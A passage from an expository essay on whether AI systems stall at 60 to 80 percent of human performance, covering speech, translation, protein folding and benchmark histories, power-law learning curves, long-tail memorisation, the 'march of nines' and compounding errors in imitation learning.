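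All of this concerns American telephone calls. In a 2018 talk, Michael Picheny, one of the IBM researchers, listed accents, noise and echo, speaking style, new subjects and other languages as problems that remained after parity. Language Log reprints his list in *All problems are not solved*. Beaver, in an article for *Interactive AI Magazine*, called the parity claims of 2016 "an uncashed check" for anyone who isn't an adult native speaker of American English with a good microphone in a quiet room. Systems have improved in the several years since these judgements, but *Beyond Fresh Starts*, an August 2026 paper on voice assistants, still uses CallHome as its harder test, thirty years after the calls were recorded.

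### Translation by the sentence and by the page

Bar-Hillel's forecast that machine translation would plateau is harder to check, because the field has never had a score that can be compared reliably from year to year. In 1966 ALPAC, an American government committee, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most American funding stopped. When statistical methods revived the field, researchers began to score programs with BLEU, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human one.

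Machine translation showed little progress for years when measured by BLEU, which scores a translation by how closely its wording matches a reference translation. In a 2017 survey of AI trends, the blogger srconstantin found that the best Chinese-to-English score in one contest was 0.30 in 2008 and 0.32 in 2012, while the best Arabic-to-English score fell from 0.48 to about 0.40. The contest texts changed, so the comparison is loose. Google switched to neural networks in 2016, and its new scores for French and German, 0.404 and 0.263, were within the range other systems had reached in 2012. Yet human judges rated the new translations 60 to 87 percent better. The judges may have been too generous, but BLEU probably missed most of the improvement, since an excellent translation may share few words with the reference.

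*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that Microsoft's system matched professional translators on a standard set of news stories. The paper defined parity as no statistically significant difference between human judges' scores for the two sets of translations. That is a weak standard, because a small test or a careless judge can also produce that result.

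Critics reran the comparison the same year. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) points out that some of the Chinese stories had been translated from English, which makes them easier to translate back. On stories first written in Chinese, the human translators still did better, and professional translators distinguished human from machine translations better than untrained judges did. In another reply, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk showed judges whole documents instead of single sentences, and the preference for the human version grew. A sentence can read well alone but give a person a different name from the one in the previous sentence. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) brings these results together and attributes the finding of parity to a weak test design that was then standard in the field.

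In translation, a claim of parity with humans failed under stricter testing, but there was no measured plateau at 60 or 80 percent of human quality. WMT, the field's yearly contest, has since moved toward stricter testing too. Its organisers subtitled their 2024 findings *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet* and their 2025 findings *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*, and for 2025 they chose harder texts and longer documents. Making a test harder is the usual response when it becomes saturated, and it doesn't show whether those systems now equal a good translator on a difficult page.

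### Ten flat years in biology

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the chain. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has tested such predictions every two years on proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100 and roughly measures how much of the chain the prediction puts in the right place. It compares predictions with laboratory measurements rather than with human predictions. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said a score of around 90 is competitive with experiments.

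From 2006 to 2016, the best team's median score in a contest to predict protein structures stayed at about 40 or lower on the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to use as a template. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a neural network trained on published structures, raised that score to just under 60 in 2018. A redesigned version reached 87 on the hardest proteins in 2020, and 92.4 across all the proteins in that year's contest.

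This was a true plateau, with many groups competing and plenty of room above the best score. The best score stayed well below the 60 to 80 band for a decade, then rose past it between one contest and the next. The original problem is now solved for most single proteins, but predicting how proteins move and bind to other molecules is still hard in late 2026.

### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about how AI develops, has tried to estimate how long programs took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best people, but the start and end dates are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses players' ratings and puts the finish at 2006, when the best program's rating passed the best person's, rather than at Deep Blue's match win in 1997. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in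 Go*, Grace (2020) had only informed guesses about the early programs. For the computer game StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, based the starting date on conversations with people who write programs to play it. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* describes its data as somewhat unreliable. For ImageNet, the photograph test, the beginners in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) were five people, some of them friends of the researchers.

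| Task | Beginner's level | Level of the best people | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (a strong professional) | about 20 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| English draughts | 1956 to 1961 | 1994 | 33 to 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |

Slow progress through the range of human skill can be mistaken for a plateau. Chess programs gained about 2,100 rating points in 49 years, an average of 43 a year, and srconstantin's graph of the later decades is close to a straight line. Anyone who looked in 1975 or 1990 would have found machines weaker than the champion and could have called that a ceiling. Go is better evidence about learned systems, because people wrote most of the chess and draughts programs by hand. Go programs had been playing better than beginners for thirty years when AlphaGo, which learned much of its play, beat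 the world's top-ranked player.

Contrary to the rule of thumb, programs tested on ImageNet did not stall at 60 to 80 percent of human performance. The best program of 2010 got 71.8 percent of the photographs right, which is 76 percent of the best volunteer's score of 94.9. Two years later a neural network got 84.7 percent right, or 89 percent of the volunteer's score. Even on the stricter human baseline from Shankar and colleagues, programs reached human level in eight years with no long pause.

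Progress on a medical task in the same series looks more like a stall. Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the back of the eye, from photographs. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson reports each system's sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes it flags, and specificity, the share of healthy eyes it passes. Eye doctors averaged 82 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity. The first program, in 1996, had 88.4 percent sensitivity and 83.5 percent specificity, so it caught more disease than the doctors but raised more than three times as many false alarms. Later programs had specificities of 77 percent in 2007, 59 percent in 2013 and 72 percent in 2016. In late 2016, Google's neural network reached 97.5 percent sensitivity and 93.4 percent specificity, about level with eight eye doctors.

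Johnson says the whole transition took about ten years, but the dates on the page span twenty. In that time, nobody reported a system that beat the doctors on both sensitivity and specificity. The falling specificities don't show that the field got worse, because the programs used different photographs and a designer can always raise sensitivity by accepting more false alarms.

### The tests of 2025 and 2026

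Recent language models have mostly passed human level without plateauing. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023) plots scores on a scale where the first system to take a test gets −1 and people get 0, which avoids crediting lucky guesses. Systems took about a year to reach 0 on GLUE, a set of language exercises from 2018, and less time on its harder replacement.

In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed groups of people on the same difficulty scale as AI models, using whatever human scores other researchers had published. On technical and scientific tests, the best models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in 2025, so any plateau between those levels was short.

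The lab itself explains why the estimate is shaky. Most of its groups are based on only two to four human scores. The lab also left out 8 of 38 benchmarks, mainly common-sense tests that are easy for people but have been hard for models. With those included, the average person came out ahead of the experts, an implausible ranking that shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of tests. A reader objected that average people still have jobs, and the lab agreed that surpassing experts on closed questions doesn't mean replacing them at work.

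FrontierMath Tier 4 is the most extreme case. When Epoch AI released its 50 research-level problems in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that affected 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and kept 43 problems in Tier 4. The corrections can't explain the rise, though. Even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer, a model could still have scored 58 percent.

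Nobody knows what share of human performance these scores represent. The nearest baseline comes from 40 strong mathematics students and specialists, who worked in teams on a different selection of FrontierMath problems and collectively solved 35 percent in four and a half hours. Earlier in 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab named FrontierMath as one of two tests on which models still could not match elite individuals.

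ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The best score was 3 percent in May 2025 and above 90 percent in July 2026. The human baseline depends on how it is measured. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, said at launch that at least two people had solved each puzzle, which gives a baseline of 100 percent, while the average test-taker scored about 60. A model that scored 60 would therefore match the average test-taker but be at the bottom of the 60 to 80 band against the 100 percent baseline. The gap between baselines is smaller on the first version of the test, where the average paid volunteer scored 77 percent and a panel scored 98.

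Systems may still be well short of people on the third version, a set of small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with its standard software around the model, and 99.9 percent with software that uses OpenAI's own way of managing the model's memory. The first score is inside the band, but the best score in the spring was 0.5 percent, so it is too early to call this a plateau.

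### Where the stalls happened

If 60 to 80 percent were a natural stopping place, the stalls should cluster there. They don't.

| Task and metric | Score during the stall | Share of the baseline | Length of the stall | What ended it | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, words right | 80 to 85% | 82 to 89% | 7 to 10 years | Neural networks, 2011 | Level with careful transcribers on American phone calls |
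| Hard proteins, GDT | About 40 | About 45% of an experiment | About 10 years | AlphaFold, 2018 and 2020 | Close to experiments for most single proteins |
| Diabetic eye disease, specificity | 83.5% at first, then lower | 88% at first, then 62 to 81% | Up to 20 years | Google's neural network, 2016 | Level with eye doctors on test photographs since 2016 |
| Translation | No common score | Unknown | Unknown | Neural networks, 2016, by judges' ratings | Disputed for whole documents and hard texts |

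Only the eye programs spent time in the band, and only if we ignore sensitivity. The first eye program already beat the doctors on that measure. Four cases are too few to rule out a weak tendency to plateau, but they give no reason to believe in one.

Steady progress wouldn't make systems likely to be found between 60 and 80 percent of an expert's score either. Suppose an expert scores 95 percent and a system's error rate halves at regular intervals. To go from 60 to 80 percent of the expert's score, the system must cut its error rate from 43 to 24 percent, which takes less than one halving. Cutting it further to the expert's 5 percent takes more than two. At a random moment during this progress, the system is almost three times as likely to be between 80 and 100 percent of the expert's score as between 60 and 80.

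A likelier explanation is that people start paying attention in that range. A speech recogniser that gets half the words wrong stays in the laboratory, but one that gets four in five right goes on sale, and buyers notice its errors. Atwood complained that he would rather type a transcript from scratch than correct every third or fourth word of a machine's. This explanation is a guess, since nobody has measured when the public notices a technology, but it would account for the number's popularity even if systems don't actually plateau there.

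### Missing cases

The record leaves out cases on both sides. A company that spends three years on a system and gets stuck at 70 percent rarely publishes the result. Such projects may be common, and counting them would support the rule of thumb.

The crossing times have the opposite fault. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that set out to answer AI Impacts' question, records that the question was about skills "where machines have surpassed humans". A list of such skills can't include a permanent plateau below human level, however many exist. The three stalls in speech, proteins and eye disease all ended, but these examples have the same bias, because people write the history of a problem after someone solves it.

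Retiring benchmarks also makes plateaus look more common than they are to anyone who looks only at current tests. Suppose researchers release ten benchmarks a year. Nine are beaten after three years and retired, and the tenth is never beaten. After ten years, 37 benchmarks are still in use, made up of 27 recent ones that will be beaten and 10 that never will. More than a quarter of the benchmarks in use are then stuck, although only a tenth of all those released are. Someone who studied only the retired benchmarks would find no stuck ones.

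### Forecasting from a stall

Someone who knows only that a system has reached 70 percent of an expert's score can predict very little about its future progress. ImageNet programs moved past that level within two years, protein prediction programs jumped past it, and the eye programs stayed near it for years.

The recent trend in the error rate on a logarithmic scale is a more useful guide, and so is whether anyone is still funding the work. If the curve has flattened despite continued effort, the cases here suggest that more of the same method won't help much and that the stall may last a decade. They also suggest that stalls end quickly, through a different method. The neural networks of 2011 cut errors by a third in one step, and AlphaFold more than doubled the best score on hard proteins in four years. A forecaster in 2010 or 2016 couldn't have predicted from the curve when either improvement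 would come. Because all the stalls described here ended, they can't be used to estimate how often a stall is permanent.

Learned systems tend to match people on the standard test first, and under harder conditions only years later, if at all. Machines matched careful transcribers on phone calls between strangers in 2017, but not on calls between relatives until 2021. In 2018, machine translation appeared to rival human translators on news sentences, but people were still arguing about whole documents years later. A headline about human-level performance is therefore decent evidence that machines will eventually match people under harder conditions, but poor evidence that they already do.

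Some researchers expect progress to stall again with current methods. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in September 2026 that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French outlet Alliancy. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Toby Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". The history of speech recognition and protein structure prediction gives them some support, since a leading method in each field stopped improving.

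Recent forecasting results count against this kind of caution. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and forecasters with strong track records, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In early 2017, srconstantin was similarly sceptical, writing that speech recognition was still far from human accuracy and that neural networks hadn't yet proved better than the existing trend in chess and Go. But AlphaGo beat the top-ranked Go player that May, and by the end of the year a neural network was playing chess at a rating near 3,500, some 600 points above any human's.

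Optimistic forecasts have also been wrong. Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Whether a forecast came true can also depend on the human baseline. In 2015, Saon and colleagues predicted that machines would reach human accuracy on Switchboard, a speech recognition benchmark, within a decade. Machines matched the 5.1 percent error rate of IBM's best human transcriber two years later, but IBM's record of 4.3 percent in 2021 was still worse than the 4 percent that Saon and colleagues had quoted for people.

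The institute's finding is about test scores, and LeCun's claim is about intelligence in general, so he could be right even if models beat every benchmark now in use. But he gives no score at which progress should stop, a weakness Papert also found in Dreyfus's claim. A checkable forecast of a stall would specify the test, the human comparison group, the level and the year.

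## Why rare cases make each further gain cost more

Learned systems usually improve more slowly as they get better. A common explanation is that a system learns the frequent kinds of case first, so its remaining errors increasingly come from kinds that are rare in the training data. This explanation has a mathematical form, which lets us estimate how much more training data the next gain will require.

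### The learning curve

A learning curve plots a system's error rate against the number of examples in its training data. Over a wide range, the curves of neural networks follow a simple formula:

error = a × n⁻ᵇ + c

Here n is the number of training examples. The constant a sets the height of the curve, and b sets how steeply the error falls as n grows. The constant c is the irreducible error, which more data of the same kind will not remove, for instance because some photographs are too blurred for anyone to judge. The error above c, called the reducible error, follows a power law, so multiplying the data by a fixed factor always cuts the reducible error by the same proportion.

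Suppose b is 0.35, c is 2 percent, and a system trained on 10,000 examples has an error rate of 22 percent. Halving the 20 points above c takes about 7 times the data, or 72,000 examples, and lowers the error rate to 12 percent. The next halving takes 525,000 examples and lowers it to 7 percent, and the one after that takes 3.8 million and lowers it to 4.5 percent. The first ten points of improvement require about 6,000 extra examples per point, while the last two and a half require about 1.3 million per point.

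In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese company Baidu measured these curves for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They trained networks on subsets of each dataset, roughly doubling the subset's size each time, and looked for the network size that did best on each subset.

Researchers at Baidu describe three regions of the learning curve. In the first, the network has so little data that it can only guess, which on ImageNet lasted until there were about 25 photographs per category. In the second, the power-law region, each new example helps the network with cases it has not seen. In the third, the curve flattens at the irreducible error. None of Baidu's real applications had reached this last region in 2017, and the researchers had seen it only in toy problems.

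A curve can also flatten because the network is too small. One of Baidu's speech networks, with 1.7 million adjustable values, stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio. Another, with 6 million, stopped at around 860 hours, while much larger ones kept following the power law. An engineer who tried only the smallest network might have concluded that speech recognition had reached its limit.

The exponent b was about 0.3 for speech and images, 0.13 for translation, and between 0.06 and 0.1 for language modelling. These differences greatly affect how much data each improvement needs. Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data, and cutting it tenfold takes 10^(1/b) times as much. Engineers call a tenfold cut "adding a nine" because it raises the success rate from 90 to 99 percent, or from 99 to 99.9.

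| Exponent b | Data needed to halve the reducible error | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.35 | 7 times | 720 times |
| 0.1 | 1,000 times | 10 billion times |

*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) used such curves to estimate how much data each field would need to reach a target error rate. It found that language would need the most because its error fell most slowly as data increased.

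The exponent also depends on the metric. For the same networks and photographs on ImageNet, b was 0.31 when the networks had one guess per photograph and 0.49 when they had five. Halving the error therefore takes about nine times as much data on the first metric and four times as much on the second.

Researchers now usually consider network size and the amount of data together. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, gives the formula they use for language models, which has one power-law term for network size, another for data, and a constant. Both exponents are about 0.34, so halving the reducible error takes about 7.7 times the data and a network about 7.7 times as large. Computation grows with the product of the two, so it rises about 59 times. "Error" here measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, not the share of questions it gets wrong.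 Novikov also notes that some researchers doubt these results and suspect that people chose favourable examples.

An exponent of 0.34 looks far better than the 0.07 that Hestness and colleagues found for predicting words, but at least part of the difference comes from the fitting method. Text is never fully predictable, so some of the loss they measured could not fall. They did not subtract a constant for that part when they fitted their language curves, which makes the curves look shallower.

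### Kinds of case that have not come up yet

The formula describes the slowdown but does not explain it. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives the power law from rare cases, using about the simplest learner possible. This learner stores every example with its answer, recalls the answer if the same kind of case recurs, and fails on any kind it hasn't stored.

Suppose the invented mole program needs to see one photograph of each kind of mole, and after that always judges that kind correctly. The most common kind makes up 61 percent of photographs, and the kind at rank k makes up 61 percent divided by k². The second kind therefore makes up 15 percent, the third 7 percent, and the hundredth about one photograph in 16,000.

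The program makes a mistake when a photograph shows a kind it has never seen. If a kind has frequency p, the chance that it is absent from n training photographs is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that the next photograph shows it is p. Multiplying the two and adding up over all kinds gives the error rate:

error = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ

This sum leads to a power law in three steps:

1. After n photographs, the program has almost certainly seen any kind much more common than 1 in n, and almost certainly hasn't seen any kind much rarer than that. The error rate is therefore roughly the combined frequency of all kinds rarer than 1 in n.
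2. Suppose frequency falls with rank as k^−(1+α), where a smaller α means that rare kinds make up more of the total. Frequency then drops to 1 in n at a rank of about n^(1/(1+α)).
3. The combined frequency of all kinds beyond rank r falls as r^−α. Putting the rank from step 2 in place of r gives an error rate that falls as n^(−α/(1+α)).

So b equals α/(1+α). For the moles, α is 1 and b is 0.5, so each tenfold cut in errors takes 100 times as many photographs.

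| Photographs | Kinds of mole seen | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | about 9 | 10% |
| 4,800 | about 95 | 1% |
| 480,000 | about 960 | 0.1% |

Progress is fast at first and slow later because some kinds are much more common than others. The three most common kinds make up 83 percent of all photographs, so a handful of examples is enough for a respectable score. By the time the program has been trained on 95 kinds, 99 of every 100 new photographs show a kind it has already learned and add nothing to its training.

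A heavier tail makes the slowdown much worse. If α is 0.1, b is only 0.09, and halving the error takes about 2,000 times as much data.

Each further tenfold cut in error takes more photographs than the last because some kinds of mole are rare. If there were just 100 kinds, all equally common, the error would fall exponentially, and each tenfold cut would take about another 230 photographs, however low the error already was.

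Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model". Real networks generalise, so they can often judge a mole of a kind they have never seen from its resemblance to others. He doesn't know whether the relation between α and b holds outside the model. When he tried the model on the text of a real book, in which more than half of the different words appear only once, a power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well. The fit got worse with more data because a book has a finite number of different words, and the error falls faster than a power law once the learner has seen nearly all of them.

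### Why single examples matter

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a network would lose a lot of accuracy if it learned only broad patterns and ignored rare cases.

He treats each category as a mixture of many smaller groups. Photographs of birds, for instance, include different species, from different angles, in leaves or against the sky. A few of these groups are common, and the many rare ones form the long tail. Many groups will have exactly one example in the dataset.

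Suppose a hospital's 50,000 photographs include a single odd-looking mole. Remembering the answer helps if the mole is of a kind that affects one patient in 50,000 and will come up again, but not if it is a one-off or a smudge on the lens. One photograph isn't enough to tell which it is. In a long-tailed dataset of n examples, groups with a frequency of around 1 in n make up a substantial part of the data, so a learner that ignores all its single examples gets many cases wrong that it could have got right. To get close to the best possible accuracy, it has to memorise the useless examples as well.

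Feldman calculates how failing to memorise rare examples affects a learner's error rate, using 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds of case whose frequencies are proportional to 1 divided by their rank. About 17 percent of the examples would be the only one of their kind. With ten equally common possible answers, the best possible learner would be wrong about 15 percent of the time, and the error rate of a learner that failed to memorise those single examples would be about 7 percentage points higher.

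Some evidence comes from privacy research. Training with differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the model, so the model can't memorise individual answers. In one set of experiments, this raised the error rate on handwritten digits from 0.8 to 2.0 percent, and on photographs of house numbers from 7.2 to 17.3 percent. In separate work, the cases that models trained this way got wrong were mostly outliers or unusual examples.

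Privacy methods could lower accuracy for other reasons, so removing examples is a more direct test. In a later study, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang identified the training examples that networks had memorised, and accuracy fell significantly when they removed them. They also found pairs of unusual images, one in the training data and one in the test, where removing the training image made networks get the test image wrong but barely changed their other answers.

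The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a network can combine rare things it has memorised to handle a combination it has never seen. If so, a hundred memorised rare things may cover far more than a hundred cases, and the tail may take fewer examples to learn than a simple count suggests.

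### How strong the evidence for rare cases is

Rare cases are only one possible cause of a learning curve that follows a power law. Novikov shows that at least two other mechanisms produce the same shape: averaging many learners that improve at different speeds, and training a single network that learns some patterns quickly and others slowly. He argues that it is practically impossible to tell from a real curve which mechanism produced it.

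He does find support for the wider idea that the curve's shape depends more on the cases than on the learner. Researchers studying debugging, assembly and repair work arrived at the same formula, b = α/(1+α), independently of those studying neural networks.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct support. The researchers predicted the exponent b for language models from the text alone. They measured how quickly the statistical link between two pieces of text weakens with distance, and how much easier the next piece becomes to predict given more of the preceding text. From these measurements they calculated b, using a formula with no adjustable parameters, and the result closely matched the curves of networks they trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles.

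This is good evidence that the data determined the exponent, at least for the two older types of network they tested. But neither statistic counts rare cases, so the result doesn't specifically confirm Hutter's explanation. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) still calls the idea that power laws in the data cause power laws in learning "a popular suggestion", and proposes testing it on artificial data whose complexity researchers can adjust.

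### The march of nines

In October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy why self-driving cars had taken so long. Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on them from 2017 to 2022, described progress as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has only the first nine, he said, and each further nine takes the same amount of work. He thought his team had got through two or three nines in about five years, and said there were more to go.

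*The March of Nines*, an essay on Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, calls the equal-work version workplace folklore and reports another in which each nine takes ten times as much work as the one before, and so more than all the earlier ones combined. Neither Karpathy nor the essay offers measurements, and Karpathy wasn't sure how many nines his own team had achieved.

The learning curve appears to contradict the equal-work rule. Each nine takes 100 times the data when b is 0.5, and 720 times when b is 0.35. Even the harsher version of that rule corresponds to a b of 1, which is about the fastest steady decline in error that Hutter's model allows when there are infinitely many possible cases.

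Karpathy's claim and the formula can both be true, because he was talking about work and the formula is about data. Suppose a company expands its fleet of cars and its computers enough to increase its useful data tenfold every year. With b at 0.5, each nine takes 100 times the data, so each takes two years and feels like the same amount of work to the engineers. At that exponent, gaining two or three nines in five years from data alone would require 10,000 to a million times as much data, so better methods presumably accounted for some of the improvement.

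The rule also holds if each month of work removes a fixed share of the remaining failures. That happens when the list of faults is finite and the faults are about equally common, as with the 100 moles. The rule stops holding when the most common faults are gone and each further fault the engineers fix accounts for a smaller share of the failures.

Under either condition, the irreducible error, c, has to be far below the target error rate. If c is 0.1 percent, no amount of data will raise a system's accuracy from 99.9 to 99.99 percent.

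Under the formula, more data keep reducing the error until it is close to c. But few organisations can collect 720 times as much data as they already have, so in practice they often need a new method to reach the next nine. The Technium claims that each nine needs a new method and that doing more of the same can never reach it, but the formula doesn't support "never".

### Ways to lower the cost

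The power law assumes that examples are drawn at random, in the same proportions as the cases the system will encounter, but engineers don't have to collect data that way.

Engineers can choose which examples to train on. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) shows that, in theory, discarding the less useful examples can make error fall exponentially rather than as a power law, if engineers can rank the examples well enough. In experiments on three image collections, including ImageNet, error did fall faster than a power law. But a reply, *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), found that methods which score each example perform much worse when they keep 30 percent of the data or less. Large savings require discarding most of the data, so it concludes that these methods can't beat the power law.

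In Hutter's model, the mole program's 4,800 random photographs include 95 kinds, so 95 perfectly chosen photographs would have taught it just as much. With one photograph of each kind, in order of frequency, b rises from α/(1+α) to α. For the moles, b rises from 0.5 to 1, so each extra nine takes 10 times as many photographs instead of 100 times as many. With a very heavy tail, where α is 0.1, b rises only from 0.09 to 0.1, and halving the error still takes 1,000 times the data. Somebody also has to find the rare photographs, so selection reduces labelling and computation more than it reduces searching.

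Choosing which examples to train on helps less here than in the 2022 theory because the program learns nothing about one kind of mole from examples of another. Novikov explains that error falls exponentially only if each chosen example teaches the system a fixed share of what it has yet to learn.

Engineers can also deliberately collect more of the rare cases. Novikov works out the best mix of training examples for four kinds of situation that occur 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent of the time. With ten examples, the rarest kind should get about 14 percent of the training examples instead of 5. That mix lowers the expected error from 6.8 percent under random collection to 4.0 percent. As the number of examples grows, the best mix approaches equal shares for every kind.

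With only five examples, however, the best mix leaves out the rarest kind. Novikov points out that this conflicts with the common practice of including at least a few examples of every kind. But his calculation counts every mistake equally, so a hospital shouldn't follow it if the rarest kind is a melanoma and the others are harmless.

Simulation can produce any number of rare cases. In Hutter's model, a simulated example would help as much as a real one, provided somebody thought of the case and simulated it accurately. Both steps become harder as systems improve. Beyond about five nines (99.999% reliability), according to The Technium, engineers are designing for events that nobody has ever seen.

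Better methods also help, but they may not make the curve steeper. Hestness and colleagues compared very different network designs and found that the better ones lowered the whole curve without changing b. They had not found anything that changed b. Lowering the curve can still reduce errors a lot. In 2011, a neural network cut speech recognition errors on phone calls by about a third. If b for speech is 0.3, getting the same cut from data alone would have taken about four times as much data. If b were 0.1, it would have taken about 50 times as much.

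The formula describes one method given more and more data, so it is a poor forecast for a field whose methods are changing quickly. The recent jump on FrontierMath, for example, came from a succession of different models.

### Sudden changes in a single skill

The mole program's overall error rate falls smoothly, but its ability to judge any one kind of mole improves all at once. It always fails on the hundredth kind until the first photograph of one arrives, typically after about 16,000 photographs, and always succeeds from then on. This lowers the overall error rate by just 0.006 of a percentage point, too little to notice on a plot, but it determines whether the program judges a patient with that kind of mole correctly.

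Networks can also learn a set of rules at about the same time. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes artificial data built from layers of hidden rules, somewhat as sentences are built from phrases and phrases from words. When all the rules are equally common, the error stays high until the training set passes a certain size, then drops steeply. Experiments with image-recognition networks confirmed this. Someone who stopped collecting data just before the drop would have reported a plateau.

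Some apparent jumps come only from the scoring. If a test gives no credit until an answer is completely right, a model can improve steadily for a long time while its score stays at zero. Novikov cites a case in which an apparent jump in a language model's ability largely disappeared when researchers switched to a metric that gave partial credit.

### Steady slowing

None of this explains why learned systems would stop at 60 to 80 percent of human performance. The mole program's accuracy rises from 60 to 80 percent between about its third and twelfth photographs, and it does not plateau in that range. In the power-law region, halving the reducible error takes the same multiple of data whether the error starts at 40 percent or 0.4 percent.

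The curve flattens at c, which depends on the task and the data. Forgetting can also create a limit. In one of Novikov's models, a learner that sometimes forgets what it has learned levels off at w/(w+u), where w is the chance of learning a case when it comes up and u is the chance of forgetting it. That limit falls between 60 and 80 percent only if learning is 1.5 to 4 times as likely as forgetting, and nothing in the model implies a ratio in that range.

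A shallow power law can look like a plateau. If b is 0.1 and the reducible error is 20 percent, doubling the data lowers it only to 18.7 percent. A team that spends a year doubling its dataset for that gain may well decide that the system has stopped improving. To tell slow progress from a real stop, the team would have to multiply its data many times and also try a larger network.

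## How the source of training limits what a system can reach

The learning curves described so far assume that the training examples resemble the cases the system will meet. This assumption fails for a program that steers a car or moves a robot's arm, because each of its actions affects which situation comes next. If it learns by copying a person, it can perform much worse than that person, and more copying may not help.

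### How small mistakes compound

In imitation learning, a system learns a task by copying a person. A computer records the person doing the task many times, including each situation and the action the person took in it. A network then learns to predict the action from the situation, much as the mole program learned to predict the right answer from a photograph. If these recordings are the only training data, the method is called behaviour cloning.

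Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a program trained by behaviour cloning can make many more mistakes than its error rate in the teacher's situations would suggest. Suppose a task has T steps, and the program picks the wrong action in a share e of the situations the teacher meets. If mistakes had no further consequences, the program would make e × T of them on average. But a mistake can lead to a situation that the teacher never met and the recordings don't cover. There the program is likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from its training data. They proved that the expected number of mistakes can grow to the order of e × T².

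With e = 0.001 and T = 100, a program whose errors don't compound makes an average of 0.1 mistakes per attempt. If errors do compound, the upper bound is 10, a hundred times as many.

A hypothetical self-driving car can reach that bound. It has to take the correct turn at a junction and then follow a road for 99 more steps. Its program takes the wrong turn on one attempt in ten and makes no other mistakes on the teacher's route, so its average error rate there is 0.001 per step. After a wrong turn, it is on a road that isn't in the recordings and gets every later step wrong. One attempt in ten therefore contains 100 mistakes, so the average is 10 per attempt. If the same risk is spread evenly along the route and the program never recovers from its first mistake, the average is about 5.

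*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports the problem in two video games. In a kart race on a track floating in space, a program learned from laps driven by a person. It kept falling off the track however many laps it learned from, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The program that learned from it often got stuck right up against an obstacle, a position the demonstrations never included.

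In both games, the score plateaued even as the researchers added data, although much higher scores were possible. Both games are far simpler than any task that endangers people.

### Asking the teacher again

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The teacher demonstrates the task, and the program learns to copy.
2. The program does the task itself, while a computer records every situation it gets into.
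3. The teacher says what the right action would have been in each of those situations.
4. Engineers add the answers to the training data, retrain the program and go back to step 2.

The training data now include situations that the program gets into through its own mistakes. If e is its error rate in the situations it reaches itself, its expected loss over T steps is at most u × e × T. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards.

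The value of u determines how much DAgger helps. If a good driver could get the car back in lane almost at once, u is about 1, and the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.1. If recovery takes five steps, the bound is 0.5. The guarantee is weakest for the kind of mistake that kills people. If the wrong action sends the car over a cliff, the teacher can't recover either, so u can be as large as T and the bound is 10 again.

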